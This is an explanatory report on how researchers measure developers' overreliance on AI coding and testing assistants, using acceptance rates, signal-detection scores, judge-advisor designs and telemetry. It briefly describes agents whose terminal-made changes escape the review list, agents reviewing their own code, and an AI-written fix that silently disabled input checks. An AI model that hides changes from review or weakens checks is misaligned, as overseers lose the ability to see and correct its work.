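# Measuring Developers' Overreliance on AI Coding and Testing Assistants

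## How developers work with coding and testing assistants

AI coding assistants are programs, based on large language models, that write, change, test or review software. A developer describes what the code should do, or starts typing, and the assistant makes a suggestion. The developer then decides whether to accept, edit or reject it. Developers overrely on the assistant when they accept wrong suggestions that they should have caught. Researchers study these decisions to measure how often that happens.

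In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in developers' work from writing code to reading, evaluating and repairing it. This is hard, they write, because developers find it more difficult to understand code they did not write, AI-generated code may contain bugs that are hidden or unlike the ones humans make, and deadlines discourage spending the time to read carefully.

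### Forms of assistance

Inline completion is the simplest form of assistance. As the developer types, the editor shows a possible continuation in dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes the controls for Copilot, a widely used assistant, in the company's code editor. Tab accepts the suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line. The developer can also ignore the suggestion and keep typing. Copilot also offers "next edit" suggestions, which propose a follow-up change elsewhere in the file. The first press of Tab moves to the proposed change, and the second accepts it.

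With chat, the developer asks for something in ordinary language and gets back an explanation or a block of code. Some editors, such as Cursor, put the chat beside the code so the developer can review a change before applying it.

A coding agent takes on a whole task from a description. It plans an approach, searches the existing code, runs commands and edits several files, often for many minutes without help. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, classifies agents separately because many have no permanent window for the developer to work in. These agents present their results as terminal output or as a diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed. The review has another class for browser-based builders, which people who are not developers use to generate entire web applications.

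Other tools write tests or review code. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. A review tool reads a proposed change and comments on it. GitHub, the code-hosting company behind Copilot, says a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from human reviewers and a significantly smaller share of those from AI agents. Of the reviews that AI agents started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment.

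The boundaries between these forms are loose. One product may offer all of them, and a developer may use several in an afternoon.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop needs a function, `apply_discount(price, percent)`, that returns a price after a percentage discount. For a price of 50 and a discount of 10%, it should return 45.

A developer using inline completion types the function's name, and the assistant suggests `return price - percent`. The line looks right at a glance, but it subtracts ten units of currency instead of ten per cent and returns 40. The **suggestion** is the first decision point. The developer can accept all or part of the line, accept it and then correct it, or dismiss it.

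Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers give agents tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the work. The typical developer planned the task, often with the agent's help, monitored the agent or did something else while it ran, and then reviewed the result. If something was wrong, the developer either sent the agent new instructions or fixed the code by hand, then reviewed it again. Some also updated the standing notes that guide the agent on later tasks.

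The developer can therefore accept or reject the agent's **plan** early on. The plan for the discount function might state that `percent` is a number from 0 to 100 and that prices round to the nearest penny. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode generally doesn't edit the source code until the developer responds. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check each edit individually, send the agent back to planning, or rewrite the plan themselves. If the developer misses a mistake in the plan, it may be hard to see later because the finished code will match the plan.

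Developers also answer **permission prompts**. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the developer allows or refuses each one. Microsoft describes a similar prompt in Copilot's agent mode before the agent runs a terminal command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If nearly all the commands were harmless, 97% could be about the right approval rate, so the figure alone cannot show whether users are approving by reflex.

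In many sessions, developers now rarely face this decision. Claude Code usually starts in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Developers therefore see few routine prompts, so researchers have few approvals to count.

When the agent finishes, the developer looks at the **diff**. With Copilot's agent in VS Code, they can press Keep or Undo for a single change, a file or everything at once. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes several details that matter for counting those clicks. The edits are on disk before the developer presses Keep, so the program already runs with them. If the developer selects the changes for the next commit (a saved step in the project's history), the editor automatically marks them as kept. Changes that the agent made through terminal commands do not appear in the list of changes. With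 Claude or Codex in the same editor, the developer compares diffs and has no Keep button.

The diff may include a **generated test**. At the heart of a test is an assertion, a line that states what must be true and fails if it is not. The agent might write:

`assert apply_discount(100, 10) == 90`

The assertion is correct, but the faulty function passes it because 100 minus 10 and 100 less 10% are both 90. An assertion with a price of 50 would have exposed the mistake. So the developer has to judge the test as well as the code, and can keep, strengthen or delete the test. One of Park and colleagues' participants looked at how many tests passed, then tried the feature by hand. Määttä and colleagues point to a less direct method, asking an AI to critique or test the code. This saves reading time but gives the developer more AI output to judge.

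The last decision point is the **pull request**, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it is merged into the main version of the software. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the process. The developer works on a separate branch and opens the request. Automated checks run the tests, colleagues comment line by line, and the developer updates the code in response. Somebody merges the change when the required reviews and checks are complete. A reviewer of the discount function can approve it, comment or request changes.

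Agents make it less clear who counts as a reviewer. According to GitHub, if a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request and the project requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number, so somebody else must approve. Copilot's reviews do not normally count either, but GitHub announced in September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that administrators can allow the tool to submit an approval that does. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files.

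### Review as a bottleneck

Assistants have made code much quicker to produce, but someone still has to review it. The clearest figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

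The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Conditions there were unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use the tools, so other firms may not have seen such a steep rise.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an obvious interest in the finding about review capacity.

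Most respondents (82%) also said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, though the depth of that review can vary. When asked about their understanding of the code, 58% said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

In blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, some practitioners call code review the new bottleneck, while others argue that human review may no longer be necessary.

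### Records, studies and their uses

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from telemetry, the usage events that a tool records automatically. For instance, He and colleagues had monthly figures for each developer on lines the AI suggested and wrote, money spent, and acceptance rates. GitHub's dashboard for Copilot's business customers shows how many inline suggestions the tool displayed and what percentage users accepted.

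Telemetry of this kind would show one suggestion and one acceptance whether the assistant suggested `return price - percent` or the correct formula. To tell the two apart, researchers need ground truth, meaning a judgement of whether the output was right that does not rely on the developer's decision. For the discount function, someone could work out prices by hand from the shop's rules and compare them with what the function returns. A trustworthy judgement is far harder to get for a large change to an old system.

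Study design also matters. In an observational study, researchers record what people do without controlling who uses the tool or when. In a randomised experiment, they randomly assign people or tasks to conditions, such as working with or without an assistant, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

In He and colleagues' observational study, developers at the company chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters had already been producing far more pull requests than their colleagues. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore have overstated the tools' effect. Instead, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed over time, relative to colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes stable differences between people, but it cannot rule out that someone changed their working habits in the same month they adopted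 the tool. The researchers say they cannot determine the exact size of the effect.

Results can also depend on definitions. Agarwal and colleagues examined public pull requests on GitHub to see whether agents' code gets less independent review than people's. The answer depended on whether they counted the developer who had set the agent to work as an independent reviewer or as the author, and either choice is defensible. Agents' code had a higher review rate than human code when that developer counted as a reviewer, and a lower rate when the developer counted as the author.

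Organisations collect these data partly to protect the quality of their software, although the LeadDev survey suggests that many make little effort to do so. In that survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said their organisations tracked how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) their tools consumed. Toolmakers use the data for design, as Anthropic did when it cited its approval figures in support of replacing most prompts with an automated check. Managers use them to compare assistants and decide which to pay for. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) promotes the company's dashboard, which breaks usage down by model and programming language, as an aid to decisions about rollout.

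Companies also use developers' decisions to train the assistants. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, of the company behind Cursor, write that Cursor's completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day and that they use records of which suggestions people accept and reject to improve it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method that turns users' responses into reward signals for Composer, the company's coding model. According to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*, GitHub's training data include outputs that users accepted or modified. A developer who accepts `return price - percent` may therefore make the next version of the assistant more likely to suggest it.

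## What counts as overreliance and how it is scored

Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, classify decisions about any kind of AI advice in the same way.

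| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A developer overrelies on an assistant by accepting an incorrect suggestion, such as `return price - percent` for the online shop's discount function, and underrelies by rejecting a correct one, such as `return price * (1 - percent / 100)`.

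Each row of the table gives a rate:

- true-acceptance rate (h) = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs shown
- false-acceptance rate (f) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown

The false-acceptance rate directly measures overreliance, and 1 − h measures underreliance. Both require ground truth, which some experiments get by planting known errors.

### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

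Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each of them accepts 80.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 74 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 6 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| h | 92.5% | 80% |
| f | 30% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.96 | 0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Ana and Ben would have the same acceptance rate in a usage log. But Ben accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, as he would if he accepted four in every five at random. Ana accepts most of the right outputs and fewer than a third of the wrong ones.

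The measure f is the share of wrong outputs that a developer accepts, which differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Ana accepted 6 of the 20 wrong outputs she saw, so her f is 30%. She accepted 80 outputs in total, so 7.5% of the outputs she accepted were wrong. A better assistant would lower that 7.5% even if Ana were no more careful, so f is the better guide to her own behaviour.

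The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates a developer's ability to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones and their general willingness to accept outputs. The theory assumes that each output gives the developer an impression of its quality, and that the developer accepts the output if that impression is above some threshold. It also assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect outputs follow two overlapping bell curves, with correct outputs tending to make a better impression.

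Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this definition for people working with decision aids. The formula is:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Ana, z(0.925) is 1.44 and z(0.30) is −0.52, which gives a d′ of 1.96. Ben's two terms are equal, so his d′ is 0. A d′ of 0 means that a developer either cannot tell right output from wrong or is not trying to.

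The criterion measures general willingness to accept:

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply both measures to people who receive AI advice. A negative c means that a person tends to accept outputs, and a positive c means that they tend to reject them. Ana and Ben both tend to accept, Ben more strongly. They accepted the same share of outputs, but their values of c differ because c gives right and wrong outputs equal weight, whereas four-fifths of the outputs they saw were right.

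No single criterion is best for every job. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate. The best criterion also depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be, so a developer working on a payment system has good reason to accept the AI's suggestions less readily than one writing a throwaway script.

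The two measures also help to show what an intervention has changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use AI advice. Adding them raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The explanations probably made people slightly more willing to accept advice rather than better at judging it, which is enough to raise the share of appropriate decisions when most advice is right.

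Neither measure is reliable with little data. If Ana had accepted none of the 20 wrong outputs, z(f) would be minus infinity, and researchers would have to adjust the figures before calculating d′. She actually accepted 6 of the 20, which is consistent with a true false-acceptance rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The formulas also assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide, which may not be true of impressions of code.

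### Trust, automation bias and complacency

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a bank adviser in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A customer who distrusts the adviser may still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, and a customer who trusts the adviser may turn down a particular recommendation.

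Developers can also rely on code they don't trust. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 build an application with their own AI tools. One of the 14 accepted code despite doubts about it because the team had already paid for the tokens, and planned to fix any bugs later. This reasoning is partly mistaken, since the money is spent whether or not the developer keeps the code. The only relevant cost is the price of another attempt, which does favour keeping it.

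Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a class on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project with it. Average trust rose, but after the project students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work. The researchers left acceptance rates out of their measure of trust because accepting code is a behaviour.

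Questionnaires about reliance are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would only predict how often people follow advice, not how often they follow wrong advice.

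Automation bias and complacency are older ideas from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". They warned that misuse can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions.

Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who answers email while an agent edits files is in that position. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than one's own judgement or other evidence. One respondent to Latif and colleagues' survey merged a change after a quick skim because the model's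 explanation sounded so confident and neatly listed the edge cases the change supposedly handled.

Both ideas could explain overreliance, but f cannot distinguish them from each other or from an honest miss, where a developer reads the code carefully and still overlooks a subtle bug. The measure f counts every wrong output people accept, including errors that no reasonable check would have found, whereas the usual complaint about overreliance is that people accept mistakes they *should* have caught. A high f is therefore a reason to look at how people checked and how hard the errors were to spot.

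### Scores that use the person's first answer

Someone who accepts right advice may have known the answer already. To find out whether the advice made a difference, Schemmer and colleagues use a design from research on human advice called the judge-advisor system. The person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer (the advisor's), and then gives a final answer. They calculate two scores:

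- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person starts wrong, the AI is right and the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person starts right, the AI is wrong and the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Overreliance in this scheme is 1 − RSR, the share of cases in which a person gives up a right answer because of wrong advice. The scores leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason for leaving these cases out.

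Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI misjudged half of them. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised RAIR to 38.87%, while RSR did not change significantly.

When these people disagreed with the AI, they mostly stuck with their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two scores together suggest otherwise.

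Berger and colleagues found somewhat better judgement across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means people could to some extent tell good advice from bad but clearly tended to reject advice overall.

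These studies are weak evidence that developers also reject too much AI output. In most of them, participants had already given their own answer, whereas a developer waiting for an agent to finish usually has none to defend. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them people answered before seeing the AI's answer. Twenty of the 22 also used novices rather than people with relevant expertise.

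The judge-advisor scores fit coding badly for the same reason. An inline suggestion appears while the developer is still typing, and people use agents to avoid writing the code themselves. Without a first answer, the denominator of either formula can't be calculated. Researchers could require developers to write their own answer first, but that would remove most of the assistant's benefit. It would also change what the researchers were trying to measure, because a developer who has just written a discount function is unusually well prepared to spot a mistake in another version.

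Disagreement is also hard to define for code. When someone judges whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, two different answers cannot both be right, but two versions of a function can look entirely different and return the same results, or both be wrong in different ways.

Without a first answer, researchers see only a decision made with AI help, which cannot show what the person would have done unaided, as Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. For example, a developer who wrongly believes that the shop's discounts are in pounds would accept `return price - percent`, but would also have written that line without the assistant. The table counts this as overreliance, although the assistant did not mislead the developer.

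The design suits some narrower jobs in software. A reviewer could decide whether a change contains a security flaw and record the verdict before seeing an AI review tool's conclusion. For writing code, h and f are more practical.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking an AI's output takes time, and the mistakes it prevents are sometimes not worth that time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance is unfair to people who make sensible choices and get unlucky. They imagine someone who is right 60% of the time, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI when unsure is plainly sensible for that person, yet it counts as overreliance in the two-by-two table whenever the AI is wrong.

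Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the person could expect the AI to do better than they would. One of their objections to grading by outcome is that the AI may give the same forecast for two loan applications that look exactly alike, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the forecast is then appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. This objection is weaker for code, because the mistake in `return price - percent` is already there when the developer accepts it, and one calculation with a price of 50 would reveal it. Looking for such mistakes still takes effort, though.

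A simple rule captures the choice. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check would catch the mistake, L the extra cost of finding it later, and C the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

p × q × L > C

Suppose 5% of an assistant's outputs are wrong, a careful reading takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and a mistake found later takes an extra two hours of the developer's time. Reading an output saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes it takes. The developer is better off skipping the check, even though every wrong output they then accept adds to f.

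The calculation changes if other people bear some of the loss. Suppose the bug makes the shop charge the wrong prices, and colleagues and customer support spend another ten hours dealing with it. The total loss is now 12 hours, and a 10-minute check saves almost 29 minutes on average. The developer still saves time by skipping the check, but the company loses time overall. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of risk to organisations, where developers accept flawed code that then disrupts the service. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the developer and still be overreliance that the employer has good reason to prevent.

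The rule also depends on the developer's estimate of p, which may be wrong. A developer who rarely checks has few chances to discover that the assistant makes more mistakes than they thought.

There is experimental evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, influenced by the effort of checking and the reward for being right. In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI. The AI's explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because a wrong path is visible at once and the reward is immediate, whereas a bug may stay hidden for months and cause trouble for somebody else.

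*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the consequences of mistakes in its score. It counts people as overrelying if, when they and the AI disagree, they side with the AI more often than an ideally rational decision-maker would. It then divides the loss from a person's mistakes into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

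For example, suppose the AI alone gets 80 decisions in 100 right and the person alone gets fewer. An ideal decision-maker using both would get 90. One who had to follow the AI as often as the real person does, but chose the best cases for it, would get 88. If the real person gets 78, the reliance loss is 2 decisions (90 minus 88) and the discrimination loss is 10 (88 minus 78). Guo and colleagues divide both by the possible gain from combining person and AI, here 10 (90 minus 80), giving losses of 0.2 and 1. Telling this person to rely on the AI a little more or less would hardly help, because they mostly lose decisions by failing to see when the AI is wrong.

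This score is more informative than f but harder to use for coding. It assumes that the person has their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so it has the same problem as the judge-advisor scores. Researchers would also need to quantify how bad each mistake is.

Companies can at least record what checking costs them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax", the cost of automated checks, review, security work and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A low figure may mean that the code was easy to check, or that people skipped tests or approved changes without reading them, so the paper warns against simply trying to minimise it.

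### Hard cases for the definition

If a developer presses Tab without reading a suggestion that happens to be correct, the two-by-two table counts this as appropriate reliance. Many people would object that the developer was lucky, and 64 of Ben's decisions could be of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance more broadly, to include handing a decision to an AI when that is undesirable as well as accepting wrong output, which would cover some of these cases.

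The narrower definition has the advantage of separating whether the developer checked from whether the result was right. Careless habits still show up in f if the developer sees enough wrong outputs. With a very accurate assistant, that could take a long time, so researchers would learn more by measuring checking directly.

Suppose a developer accepts the faulty discount function, then fixes it when an automated test fails ten minutes later. This counts as overreliance if the study scores the decision to accept the suggestion, but not if it scores the decision to merge, because the bug was gone by then. Researchers therefore need to specify which decision they are scoring.

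The developer's intention also matters. Many people accept code so that they can run it and start checking it, so counting acceptance as a final judgement would overstate overreliance. However, tests catch only what they test for, and the agent's assertion about a price of 100 would miss this bug. Latif and colleagues heard of code that passed a quick demonstration and failed later, including a fix that had silently turned off the checks on users' input.

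The same study shows why the timing of scoring matters in surveys. Nearly all its respondents (99.1%) said they had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure is not a false-acceptance rate, because it covers each person's whole history with AI tools and doesn't count the wrong outputs they rejected.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer to compare a decision with. Similarly, developers can reasonably disagree about which library to use or how to divide a program into files. Even in the discount function, neither rounding to the nearest penny nor leaving the result unrounded is wrong if the shop has no rule about it.

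Researchers can narrow the question to whether the code meets its written requirements. They can also ask several experienced developers to judge each output and exclude outputs they disagree on. That makes the ground truth more trustworthy, but f then covers only clear-cut errors, and developers may most need good judgement in the arguable cases.

Output can also be partly right. Suppose an agent writes ten functions, one of which contains a bug, and a developer rejects the whole change. If researchers score the change as a whole, the developer has correctly rejected one wrong output. If they score each function, the developer has rejected one wrong output and nine right ones, which looks like severe underreliance. Scoring smaller pieces can also miss mistakes. One of Latif and colleagues' participants found that an application's server and web page no longer used the same format for the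 data they exchanged. Each half could look correct on its own, and the mistake appeared only when someone compared them.

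## What logs of accepted and rejected output show

Coding assistants log a series of timestamped events for each suggestion. For the discount function, the log might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11.0 | The editor requests a suggestion |
| 10:02:11.4 | `return price - percent` appears on screen |
| 10:02:12.6 | The developer presses Tab |
| 10:09:40 | The developer changes the line to `return price * (1 - percent / 100)` |
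| 10:31:05 | The developer commits the file |

The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that developers accept, so this suggestion counts as accepted. Retention is how much accepted code is still in place, unedited, after a set time. In this case the result depends on the time chosen, because the wrong line is still there after five minutes and gone after ten. The committed file contains a correct function and no sign of the mistake.

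### Which suggestions count as shown

An "acceptance rate" can be calculated from the number of suggestions requested, the number that appeared or the number that stayed on screen. Suppose an editor requests 1,000 suggestions in a week. Of these, 400 never appear because the model responds too late or the tool filters them out. Another 200 appear while the developers are still typing and disappear at the next keystroke. If the developers accept 100 of the remaining 400, the acceptance rate is 10% of the suggestions requested, 17% of those that appeared or 25% of those that stayed on screen.

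*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrowest of these denominators for CodeCompose, an assistant that Meta built for its own engineers. It counts only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that developers had a chance to see and understand them. Of the 4.5 million such suggestions shown to 16,000 developers across nine programming languages, 22% were accepted. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* had used the same cut-off for an earlier tool and reported a 25% acceptance rate. Both tools are several generations old, but the choice of denominator matters just as much for newer ones.

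The 750-millisecond cut-off mainly removes suggestions that people typed past, which raises the acceptance rate. People can notice a line of code in that time but can rarely check it. If the cut-off also removes suggestions accepted faster than that, it discards the acceptances that left the least time for reading, which a study of overreliance should keep.

Murali and colleagues also measured how much code came from the assistant. They compared the length of accepted suggestions with the number of characters developers typed, excluding large pastes and automated restructuring. By this measure the assistant's share was 8%, while developers accepted 22% of its suggestions. Neither figure measures what developers did with the text afterwards.

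The timing of suggestions can greatly change how often developers accept them. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, gave an assistant to a university research group and analysed data from the nine developers who used it regularly. At first the assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke, and the developers accepted 267 of 5,460 suggestions (4.9%). With a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds before each suggestion, they accepted 189 of 1,225 (15.4%). When the pause adapted to their recent decisions, they accepted 192 of 1,032 (18.6%). The three phases ran one after another, so growing familiarity or a change of task may account for some of the rise.

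The researchers called a rejection "blind" if it came within 0.3 seconds, on the grounds that nobody could have read the suggestion by then. Blind rejections fell from 8.7% of all rejections in the first phase to 0.36% in the last. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 8.3% to 0.36%, but the 8.3% is a share of all suggestions and the 0.36% a share of rejections.)

But blind rejections explain little of the difference in acceptance. Excluding the 453 in the first phase raises the acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. The log is consistent with two explanations for the rest of the difference. Many suggestions may have stayed up for longer than 0.3 seconds and still gone unread, or people may pause when they are unsure what to write next and so welcome help more at that moment.

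Acceptance also depends on the developer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used 66,329 logged suggestions from a large technology company to predict, before each suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. Their model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Two of its most useful inputs were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate. That rate reflects habit and gives no direct evidence about whether the next suggestion is correct.

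Because habits differ so much, the heaviest users can dominate a company's acceptance rate. If one developer sees 900 suggestions and accepts 10%, while a colleague sees 100 and accepts 60%, the pooled rate is 15%, but the average of their individual rates is 35%. When the first developer goes on holiday, the pooled rate rises to 60%, although neither developer's habits have changed.

### What happens after Tab

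In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) tracked what happened to suggestions after users accepted them. Ansible is a language for automating the set-up of computer systems. When a user describes a task in a line of English and presses Enter, Lightspeed suggests the code, about six lines on average. The researchers analysed 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day between April 2023 and May 2024.

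| What happened to the suggestion | Number | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and left unedited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted, less than half edited | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted and lightly edited, but with a different module | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted, half or more edited | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Not accepted | 21,161 | 34.1% |

The first five rows add up to an initial acceptance rate of 65.9%. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the "strong acceptance rate" of 49.1%, which counts only the first two rows. It excludes suggestions that users deleted or heavily rewrote, and those in which they replaced the module, the component that carries out the task. A stricter measure that counts only unedited suggestions would give 40%.

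The strong rate is a better guide to how useful the suggestions were, but an edit or deletion doesn't show that a suggestion was wrong. Users changed the module in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of those they shortened its name, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which refers to the same module. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that users who deleted a suggestion may have found the grey preview hard to read and accepted the code to see it properly, or may have been trying out different descriptions and throwing away the results.

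The unedited suggestions are a bigger problem for measuring overreliance. Some of those 24,811 were presumably wrong in ways the user did not notice, and these mistakes count as fully retained. A careful developer who corrects half of the assistant's output will therefore have lower retention than a careless one who corrects nothing.

The gap between Lightspeed's 65.9% and CodeCompose's 22% also doesn't show that Ansible users are less critical. Lightspeed users had just asked for the code they were shown, whereas CodeCompose made suggestions while people typed. Sahoo and colleagues also excluded everyone who tried Lightspeed for only a day.

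Retention figures are just as hard to compare, because studies track suggestions for different lengths of time. The log that Jiang and colleagues used records edits to an accepted suggestion only until the developer next requests one, which may be seconds later. Sahoo and colleagues compared suggestions with later contents of the user's file. Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*, surveyed 29 developers and observed 10, and found that they often changed their minds about code, keeping only 52% of the original suggestions. With ten people, one developer who kept unusually little could shift that figure by several points. Like the Lightspeed deletions, it still suggests that the first decision is often provisional.

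Some logs record edits without linking them to any suggestion. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that makes code editors, counted each user's delete and undo actions per month and compared people who used AI with people who didn't. Such totals can show that AI users delete more, but deleting a bad suggestion counts the same as deleting one's own old code. The researchers looked for patterns rather than causes.

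### Why agents have no accept event

Agents usually edit the file before the developer decides whether to keep the change, and the developer has to act only to remove it. Logs therefore contain no event for a change the developer kept, whether the developer read and approved it or never looked at it.

A developer's disagreement can show up in the logs when they tell the agent what it got wrong, stop it in the middle of a task, or restore an earlier version of the file. Researchers therefore look for these objections and treat their absence as acceptance, some more cautiously than others.

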